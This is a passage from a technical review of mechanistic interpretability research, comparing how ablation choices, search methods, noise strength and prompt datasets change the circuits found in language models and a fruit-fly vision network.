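A second circuit shows how the inserted value can affect the score. Pythia-2.8B, a language model, can recall whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, they removed information about the athlete, and the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they used resample ablation instead, it was never right, because the inserted activations came from a corrupted prompt that always named an athlete from a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer.

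Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resample ablation to find circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated, and circuits that did well under other ablations generally kept most of the model. If this is right, a smaller circuit's score depends more on the values inserted around it, which makes it harder to find a circuit that is both small and independent of the intervention.

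The choice of ablation can also change the result of a comparison between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs used to extract them when tested with resample ablation. The advantage vanished under zero ablation, and in two models it reversed. It was not statistically significant in any model under mean ablation. They attribute the original advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation.

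### A program with two correct circuits

When a circuit scores badly under a new ablation, either the circuit or the test could be at fault. To find out which, Miller and colleagues studied a model whose algorithm they knew. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, without training. One such program, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

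The compiled model has an edge from the input to an attention head in its second layer. The head uses only the token positions from this edge. Positions are the same in every string, so when a researcher replaces the edge's activation with its value on another string, the head receives the same positions and the output doesn't change. Replacing the activation with zero removes the positions, and the program fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

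Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare three search algorithms, taking the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. But all three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead took the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered it perfectly, and matching the ablations gave the same result for a second small compiled program. The algorithms had appeared to make mistakes because their results were compared with a circuit defined by a different ablation.

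This is the same situation as the toy network with the constant h₁, but in a working transformer. The program explains both circuits and predicts exactly where they differ, so the difference isn't evidence that the model lacks a fixed structure. It does show that a set of prompts isn't enough to pick out one correct circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

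### Changing only the replacement value

No one has a source program for a trained language model, so it is harder to tell why two circuits differ. The search method can also change the circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran ACDC with both resample and zero ablation and found that changing only the order of heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits. A fair comparison of interventions has to keep the search method fixed and change only the replacement value.

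*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It reports each circuit's size and its overlap with a central, "median" circuit. In six cases, we can calculate from these figures how many edges the resample and mean-ablation circuits share. The last column gives the proportion of prompts on which each circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

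| Model and task | Edges, resample | Edges, mean | Shared edges | Circuit error, resample / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 11% / 12% |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% / 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 5 | 5 | 65% / 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 26 | 26 | 26 | 80% / 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 25 | 24 | 24 | 75% / 73% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 28 | 16 | 20% / 19% |

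In every row, the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, so changing the replacement value never swapped some edges for others. This fits the fixed-structure view better than the faithfulness scores do. But in three of the Llama rows, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on most prompts, so they explain little, and agreement about a single edge is weak evidence. The informative cases are IOI in GPT-2 small, where the circuits are identical, and Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where mean ablation added 12 edges to the 16 found with resample ablation.

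The Greater-Than circuit changed more between two versions of mean ablation than between mean and resample ablation. When Méloux and colleagues used position-specific means, EAP-IG returned 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the 28 in the ordinary mean circuit. The error also rose from 19 to 41 per cent.

The search method could matter more than any of these choices. For IOI in GPT-2 small, with resample ablation throughout, ordinary EAP produced a 12-edge circuit whose Jaccard index with the 20-edge circuit was 0.39. A version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over internal activations instead of inputs produced five edges, only one of which was in the 20-edge circuit. The errors were almost the same, at about 10 per cent. If two papers used different search methods as well as different ablations, a reader comparing their circuits could easily mistake an effect of the search method for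 an effect of the ablation.

### The strength of the intervention

Researchers can also keep the kind of intervention fixed and vary its strength. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompt's token embeddings in GPT-2 small and used the result as the corrupted run. They tried nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between circuits, had its largest standard deviation relative to its mean near an amplitude of 0.2. They conclude that a circuit depends on the size of the perturbation.

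Each noise amplitude has its own overlap score, so the measure appears to compare circuits found at the same amplitude. Overlap varied most from pair to pair at amplitudes near 0.2, but the scores do not show how many edges a circuit found at 0.01 shares with one found at 5. The variation may peak near 0.2 because weak noise leaves the behaviour intact and strong noise destroys it, while intermediate noise disrupts it on only some draws. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely varying the amplitude to separate components that matter at every strength from those that matter only in a narrow range.

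A stronger intervention can produce a different ranking of components than a weaker one, even if both measurements are exact, because components interact. Suppose a model's output is a × b, and both a and b are 1. Replacing a with 0 lowers the output by 1, but it would have had no effect if b had been 0, so the measured effect of a depends partly on b. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the indirect effect measured by activation patching generally contains such interactions. They grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, but are negligible if the model's response between the two is nearly linear.

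This also limits how far researchers can generalise from patching one component at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) finds that such experiments cannot in general show whether a head's effect would stay the same after a change elsewhere in the circuit. The paper tests this directly with two interventions that single-component patching omits.

### A leak in a model of the fly's visual system

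The largest difference between ablations comes from outside language models. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied flyvis, a neural network whose wiring follows a map of the neurons in a fruit fly's visual system. Researchers had trained its remaining parameters to estimate motion in videos. The network has 604 connections, each representing all the contacts from one type of cell to another. With so few connections, Dhawan could ablate each one in turn and measure its effect without relying on gradients.

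Dhawan searched greedily, adding one connection at a time, for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's behaviour with all other connections ablated. A set passed if the network's motion estimate had roughly the right direction and size on at least six of eight video clips and overall activity did not grow too large. With zero ablation, the search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of ten trained networks. With mean replacement, it found passing sets in 16 of 20 cases (ten networks with two stimuli each), with a median of 4.5 connections.

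Only 3 of the small sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that reads out motion. In the other 13, the remaining connections could not have carried anything computed from the image to the output, so the information must have come from the replacement values. The results therefore can't be taken at face value as evidence of two very different mechanisms, one spread over much of the network and one consisting of four or five connections.

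Dhawan traced the leak to how the means were calculated. Each ablated connection received its time-averaged current from the intact network's run on the same clip. Averaging removes changes within a clip but keeps differences between clips. Together, the averages on about 600 connections held enough information about the direction of motion for the readout to report it correctly. The search had found a few connections that worked well with this leaked information.

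To remedy this, Dhawan calculated the means from six other videos, none of which showed motion in the direction under test. This moderately changed the measurements of single connections. On average, about 16 of the 20 connections with the largest effects remained in the top 20, and the rank correlation across all 604 connections was 0.79 for one behaviour and 0.70 for another. A leak through one connection at a time evidently distorts the results much less than a leak through nearly all of them at once. Dhawan reports the search for sufficient sets only for zero ablation and the leaking mean, so it is unclear how many connections would be sufficient with the corrected mean.

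The zero-ablation result also doesn't prove that the behaviour needs more than 60 connections, because a greedy search can miss a good set if several connections are useful only together. Silencing most of a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back on itself, may also leave the remaining cells with too little input to work normally. The comparison therefore shows that one intervention was faulty, but it doesn't establish the size of the real circuit.

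### Different interventions as different questions

Miller and colleagues interpret disagreements between ablations as the result of testing for different things, so two circuits can differ without contradicting each other. For the IOI task, a circuit found with zero ablation would include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that tendency, because every reference prompt also calls for a name, and so isolates how the model chooses between the names.

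In FlyHack, Dhawan used EAP to estimate the effect of setting each connection to zero. For the two behaviours, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 with the measured effects of doing so, but only 0.19 and 0.06 with the effects of inserting the corrected mean. When Dhawan recalculated the estimates for mean replacement, the correlations with those effects rose to 0.88 and 0.86. EAP therefore worked well for both interventions when the estimates and measurements used the same one. Even the mismatched estimates were good at separating the 20 most important connections from the rest, so changing the intervention affected the sizes of the effects more than which connections mattered.

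This reply is convincing when someone can say in advance how the questions differ and how that should change the circuit. In the compiled model, we can predict from the program that the two circuits will differ by one edge, and they do. Without such a prediction, the reply could be used to excuse any disagreement. Mean and resample ablation are supposed to address nearly the same question, since both keep what is constant across the reference prompts and remove what varies. Yet mean ablation added 12 edges to the Greater-Than circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and it reduced the scores of two of the circuits in *Circuit Condensation* to zero. Until someone identifies a difference between the questions that explains those 12 edges, they are evidence against the claim that sound methods agree on one circuit, unless one of the two methods is unsound.

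### Activations the model never produces

A defender of fixed structure can argue that some interventions are unsound because they put the model into states it never enters on its own. This objection is usually made against zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments but repeated them with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, as Wang and colleagues had objected.

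Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an intervention can mislead by putting a network in a state that natural inputs don't produce. In their example, a small network assigns inputs to class A or class B, answering A if three hidden units add up to more than zero. The third unit is 0 on every natural input. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes' activations. The answer changes to A as expected, but for one of the two kinds of B input, the positive sum comes entirely from the third unit, a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

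Even an intervention that inserts only natural values can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the shape. Ablating edges also creates unnatural states, because a head in the circuit sends its clean output along some edges and a corrupted output along others, whereas in an ordinary run it sends the same value to every later component. If unnatural states were enough to disqualify an experiment, they would disqualify resample ablation too.

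A weaker version of the objection is that interventions are less trustworthy the further they push activations from their natural range. Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether this distance is a useful warning sign in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. After each successful intervention, they switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

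Distance from natural activations was a poor way to identify misleading interventions, meaning those that succeeded through a hidden pathway. In one task, Liu and Chen edited an internal activation to try to change the models' choice between "he" and "she". Two common measures of distance did worse than guessing. The probability that a misleading intervention was further from natural activations than one that succeeded properly was between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5. On the study's other task, verb agreement, this probability never exceeded 0.62. A researcher who discarded the most distant interventions would therefore have kept many of the misleading ones.

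Liu and Chen developed a better test, which forces later neurons back into the range they show on natural inputs and checks how much of the effect survives. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. The figure reached about 30 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, but only on verb agreement and with a search method barred from using the directions known to carry the real signal. These figures could be too low, because the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. The interventions also changed one position in one layer, while a faithfulness test may ablate thousands of edges at once. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss disagreements about GPT-2's circuits by calling the interventions unnatural, without showing that the unnatural activity caused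 the disagreement.

### Choosing the best constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) wanted a replacement value that researchers could defend on principle. They begin by asking how well a model could perform a task without a given component. Answering this requires a replacement that carries no information about the current input, and they call a method that meets this condition a total ablation. Zero ablation, mean ablation over a fixed set of prompts, and resampling from a random input all qualify.

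Replacing a component's value can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the model needed, and it may also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The athletes' sports show the second effect, because the inserted activations made the model favour the wrong sport. Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they choose the constant that does the least damage:

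a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X with the component set to a), M(X)).

Here X is a prompt from the task, M(X) is the model's normal output, and L measures the difference between two outputs. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean.

No total ablation can do less damage than this one. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. If a method draws its replacement at random and independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the values it might draw. That average cannot be lower than the minimum of g, which is g(a*).

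For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resample ablation. The extra damage under the other three methods must come from the values they inserted rather than from lost information, because the optimal constant contains no information about the prompt either.

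Circuits also have lower loss under optimal ablation. When Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, those they found and tested with optimal ablation had 62 per cent less loss than those found and tested with mean ablation, and 88 per cent less than with resample ablation. The hand-found IOI circuit was also closer to the best one under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss, whereas under the other ablations even smaller circuits had 84 to 85 per cent less. This supports the fixed-structure view because it suggests that spoofing caused some of the hand-found circuit's apparent faults and that the people who found it had identified most of the important parts.

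But the optimal constant depends on the prompts and the measure of loss as well as on the component. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, it also depends on the circuit, because the best constants change with the edges that remain. Li and Janson could not use ACDC or EAP with optimal ablation because they would have had to find new constants for every candidate circuit.

Optimal ablation also hides a network's dependence on a constant. In the toy network it would leave h₁ out of the circuit, as resampling does, even though the network fails when h₁ is zero. Optimisation might also find constants that work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen found a similar problem with distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in a model's activations to swap between prompts. When they trained it on models with planted pathways that detectably affected individual neurons,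 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. No one appears to have run the equivalent test on optimal ablation.

### Can any class of interventions be privileged?

Some rules for choosing interventions can be justified without knowing the mechanism. If a circuit without a path from input to output passes a faithfulness test, the replacement values must be leaking information. Dhawan could reject the same-clip mean for this reason without knowing how flyvis detects motion. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges. Rules like these exclude faulty experiments, but they still allow zero, mean and optimal ablation, which give different results.

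Researchers may have to choose between leaking less information about the input and keeping the inserted activations realistic. In the most popular form of resample ablation, the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one. Li and Janson point out that this can leak useful information about the input, so the method is not a total ablation. But the shared words also keep the inserted activations consistent with the rest of the run, which reduces spoofing. For that reason, Li and Janson think the method may be the best of the older ones.

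Interventions separate one component's contribution from another's by creating combinations of activations that do not occur naturally. Strictly limiting interventions to those that leave the whole network in a state it could reach by itself would make it impossible to isolate a component, because setting every activation to the value it takes on a real prompt is equivalent to running that prompt. Researchers therefore have to decide which unnatural combinations are acceptable.

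Grant and colleagues argue that this decision depends on the claim under test. Suppose an intervention changes a layer's activations in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The change is harmless for a claim about the model's output, but may not be for a claim about what an individual weight contributes to the calculation. They conclude that no complete list of harmless changes can exist "without assuming the superiority of some scientific claims/assumptions over others".

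So no class of interventions is best for every purpose, but researchers can choose an intervention without already knowing the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues took their means from prompts with three different names, they assumed that the task was to choose between names and that the grammar of the sentence was background. They could make this assumption about the task without knowing which heads performed it. Once a researcher has fixed the task and the question, some interventions are better than others. For example, optimal ablation is the right choice for measuring how well a model could do a task without a component's information.

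Researchers can also make a claim about a whole range of replacement values instead of relying on one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with software that proves properties of neural networks. The circuits it finds are guaranteed to agree with the full model for every replacement value within a continuous range. Researchers still have to choose the range, but the choice is explicit, and widening the range makes the claim less dependent on it. The paper applies the method only to vision models, where its circuits were substantially more robust than those found by standard methods.

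An approach that takes less work is to look for what several interventions have in common. For each of two behaviours in flyvis, Dhawan listed the 20 connections with the largest effects under zero ablation, under the corrected mean, and under replacement with currents from a different stimulus. On average, 6.6 connections appeared in all three lists for one behaviour and 5.3 for the other, while three random lists of 20 from 604 connections would share about 0.02. This overlap is far too large for a pure local-summary view, on which one list should not help predict the others. Still, about 14 of the 20 places in each list depended on the intervention. Dhawan calls the shared connections a "stable core", meaning only that they rank highly under all three replacements, and they have not been shown to produce the behaviour by themselves.

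## Changing the inputs changes the circuit

Circuit searches average each edge's effect over a dataset of prompts, so a new dataset can give a new circuit even if the model, the ablation and the search method stay the same. If the new dataset is another sample of the same kind of prompt, the difference is noise and should shrink as datasets grow. If it contains a different kind of prompt, the model may be computing the answer differently, and only then is the difference evidence that the circuit isn't fixed across inputs.

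### How much an edge's effect varies

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues first measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts, using exact patching rather than gradient estimates. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. For example, an edge that lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on average might lower it by 0.1 on one prompt and 0.3 on another. When they used EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added considerable noise.

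They conclude that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". But a head that always copies names in the same way will still matter more on prompts where the rest of the model favours the wrong name. Variation of this size also need not make the average unreliable. Over 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 per cent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 15 per cent if it is one and a half times the mean. Errors like these will rarely hide an important edge, but they can easily reorder edges near the cut-off for inclusion and so change which ones are in the circuit.

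### Circuits from resampled prompts

To see how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original dataset at random, with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each one and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The Jaccard index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. It averaged 0.790 when they instead generated new datasets for the same task, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, though the paraphrasing average excludes verb agreement. On IOI and Greater-Than alone, the three averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

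These averages combine circuits of very different quality. Each error in the table is again the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model disagreed.

| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
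| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

In four of the six Llama rows, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 66 per cent of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour do not explain it, so differences between them do not show that faithful circuits differ. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits matched the model poorly and overlapped little, while the circuits from new datasets were much more faithful and overlapped by 0.86.

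Oddly, reusing the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. The errors on IOI also differ so much between the two experiments that the prompt sampling was probably not the only difference. High overlap also doesn't guarantee a good circuit. The Llama circuits for verb agreement resembled one another much more than they resembled the model, and GPT-2's perfect overlap score on that task comes from a circuit with a single edge.

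The Greater-Than results are the study's best evidence that fairly faithful circuits change with the sample, because poor faithfulness can't explain them. The Llama circuits for this task matched the model on about four fifths of prompts, yet their bootstrap overlap was only 0.42 and 0.33. An overlap of 0.33 means that two circuits of 16 edges share eight. For IOI in GPT-2 small, where circuits had about 20 edges, an overlap of 0.67 means that they share about 16.

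Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the single-edge circuit meets this criterion. They also note that the index might not reveal a stable "functional core" surrounded by edges that appear in only some samples.

The circuit also depends on how researchers combine scores from different prompts. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG with resample ablation gave a circuit of 16 edges when Méloux and colleagues summed each edge's scores and one of 10 edges when they took the median. All 16 edges, but only three of the 10, belong to the 28-edge circuit found with mean ablation. The sum and median circuits therefore share at most three edges, yet both have an error of 20 per cent. A sum can favour an edge with a very large effect on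 a few prompts, whereas a median favours one with a moderate effect on most of them. If that is why the circuits differ, each describes a different aspect of how the model handles the same dataset.

A few edges do recur in most circuits, even when the data and method change. For the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data, the ablation, the estimator and the selection rules together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, but seven appeared in more than 80 per cent.

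### Copying common and rare words

Edge overlap cannot show whether two different circuits do different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether they do, using a task whose rule stays the same when the words change. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next.

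They sorted words by how often they occur in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and built prompts from four frequency bands. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands. For each condition, they generated three independent datasets and ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The four largest models got at least 92.9 per cent of prompts right in every band. Pythia-70m, the smallest, got between 30 and 67 per cent right, so its results are harder to interpret.

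At first the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two lower frequency bands scored 92.1 per cent on words from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer words. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands.

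But the last difference was small, between 0.013 and 0.032. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Most of the disagreement would have appeared even if Bayat Makou and colleagues had repeated the search on new words of the same frequency. Those repeated searches gave equally good circuits, since a circuit from one dataset did as well on another dataset from its band, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

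Each band's circuit also worked on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits had an average accuracy of 0.88 on their own band and 0.86 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared them with a core containing only the edges found in all five conditions. Adding the rest of a band's circuit to this core raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. In Pythia-70m, 81 per cent transferred. Adding the same number of random edges to the core in Pythia-1.4b raised accuracy by only 0.010.

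They describe the added edges as specific to one band, but the increases equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, so the added edges seem to include many that several bands share. The test is therefore better evidence about whole circuits than about edges unique to one band. The unique edges are also unlikely to do anything special for their band, because they achieved zero accuracy by themselves and only 1 to 2 per cent of them reappeared in all three searches.

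The core common to all five conditions was not enough for the task. Alone, it kept 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m and only 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4b. A larger core, made up of all edges found in at least three conditions, closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in the models above 70 million parameters. When several edges are interchangeable, ACDC may keep a different one each time, so keeping only the edges found in all five conditions can leave out a function that every circuit performs.

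The heads in the strict core fit a known account of copying, in which previous-token heads record what came before each word and induction heads use that record to find what followed the current word when it appeared earlier. In Pythia-1b, all the induction heads were in the core. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models, without relying on ACDC's circuits, by replacing the activation at the end of one prompt with the activation from another. In models above 70 million parameters, this made the model output the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

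Word frequency had one effect that was not an artefact of the search. The models settled on rare words later, 78 to 90 per cent of the way through their layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. The same copying mechanism can apparently need more layers to produce a clear answer when the word is rare.

In a second set of 75 circuits, for verb agreement, circuits from different bands again had different edges but transferred well, and a core of edges found in at least three conditions kept nearly all the accuracy. However, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and this time the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. The apparent specialisation on the copying task therefore doesn't reflect a general rule about rare words.

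### Which connections count as the circuit

A less strict test would have hidden much of this variation. Researchers keep only the selected connections in an edge-level test, but in the less strict source-level test they also keep the selected components' other outgoing connections. The strict core scored between 0.12 and 0.62 in the edge-level test and between 0.51 and 0.99 in the source-level test. The difference reached 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b.

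A source-level test includes all of each component's outgoing connections, so it can treat two circuits with the same components but different edges as identical. Researchers who report that a circuit transfers to new inputs need to specify whether the selected edges transferred or the components with all their outgoing connections.

### Could the method have missed a real difference?

ACDC and the transfer test might make any two conditions look interchangeable. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

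Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. So the researchers knew before they searched for circuits that the two rules depended on different components.

The usual procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits found on different datasets for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789. For circuits of different rules, the index was 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit's accuracy was 0.999 on its own rule and 0.577 on the other. Guessing would give about 0.5, since the scoring compared only the two rules' answers.

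This control makes the result on word frequency much more convincing, but the two rules were unusually easy to separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not show whether their procedure would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model. The transfer test could also miss an advantage in accuracy smaller than 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the test could also miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions.

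The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the inputs. Within that range, it counts against both pure views. The fixed-structure view predicts that two runs of the same method on similar data will return the same edges, and they did not. But the circuits worked far better on words from other frequency bands than arbitrary edges would, which the local-summary view does not predict. Changing word frequency is also a mild test, because the copying rule stays the same.

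### Prompts that seem to change the computation

Swapping the order of the names in an IOI prompt is a larger change. If the usual example begins "When John and Mary" instead of "When Mary and John", the right answer, Mary, becomes the second name instead of the first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters based on wording.

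Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. When a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the vectors at those tokens into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. It removes these contributions from the attention calculation, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the circuit's edges, and the process repeats for the heads that supplied them. ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so differences between the clusters cannot come from the choice of corrupted prompt, but it still defines importance by one kind of removal.

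Because each edge includes a direction, Franco and colleagues could see when the same head received different information. Head 9.9, a name mover, received signals with negative cosine similarity for the two orders, meaning that they pointed in nearly unrelated or partly opposite directions. When the answer was the second name, four heads marked that name with a signal that an automated system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9.9 then matched this signal with one at the end of the sentence. When the answer was the first name, head 9.9 relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

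The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. A language model wrote them, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their labels fitted the text that activated them. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive. The clusters do not depend on the labels, but they do not show that a circuit for one order would fail on the other. Franco and colleagues did not test whether it would.

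These results are also consistent with the findings on word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked only at edges between whole components, and say they did not test for specialisation in the features inside a component. A head could keep its place in the circuit while receiving different signals, as head 9.9 seems to do. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in a multilingual model clustered first by name order and then by language, although prompts in different languages used many of the same components.

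A model can also produce identical text in apparently different ways. Language models sometimes get stuck in loops, repeating the same phrase. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) collected ordinary sentence openings that led Pythia-1.4b into such loops. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing two copies of the repeated phrase, which also led the model to keep repeating it. This let them compare how the model produced the same output after natural text and after an obvious pattern to copy.

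After natural text, the model was confident in the repeated words from the start. After copied text, it became confident only after about two repetitions. Two heads favoured continuing the loop in both cases, though to different degrees. A third head did so strongly only after natural text, and a fourth only after copied text. After copied text, some heads also favoured breaking the loop, and more did so as the repetition went on. When the researchers made the model sample less likely words, it was more likely to change the repeated phrase after natural text and to keep it after copied text.

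Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this as a case of genuine specialisation, but the evidence does not meet the standard they recommend. Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate the heads or test whether a circuit for one condition worked in the other. They trained a map from each head's output to the vocabulary and checked whether the result favoured continuing the loop. This can show what information a head's output contains, but not whether the repetition depends on it. The prompts also differed in how much repetition the model had already seen, which could explain some of the delay. In Pythia-70m, the smallest model, the same two heads were prominent in both conditions, so any separation into two mechanisms appears weaker there.

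### The IOI circuit on new prompts

When a circuit fails on new prompts, its heads may have changed roles, or the circuit may lack something that the new prompts require. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines this with two variants of IOI, DoubleIO and TripleIO, which mention the indirect object two or three times. The original circuit was less faithful to GPT-2 small on both variants. But most of its heads retained their original functions, and their attention scores typically stayed within 0.05 of those on ordinary IOI prompts. Only S-inhibition head 8.6 changed substantially.

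Several heads, especially the name movers, changed their attention more in the full model than in the circuit. The name movers have the same weights in both, so other components must supply the inputs that make them respond differently. The circuit evidently leaves out some influence on the name movers that matters on the new prompts. The 26-head circuit therefore fails to cover the new inputs, but this is not evidence that its heads acquire new roles.

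Earlier results from Wang and colleagues hinted at a gap between discarding repeated names and what the model actually does. They inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, which would leave a model that only discarded repeated names with no basis for choosing. GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name more than three quarters of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

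### Stability and generalisation

If a model really applies one procedure to a task, its circuit should stay much the same across different versions of the task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses this idea to study where a model's abilities break down. Sun avoids choosing a cut-off by giving every edge a score,

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)],

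where L measures performance on a set of prompts. The scores for all the edges form a "soft circuit". To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the edges by their scores in each and calculates the rank correlation. A model is stable if the average correlation between versions exceeds a chosen level.

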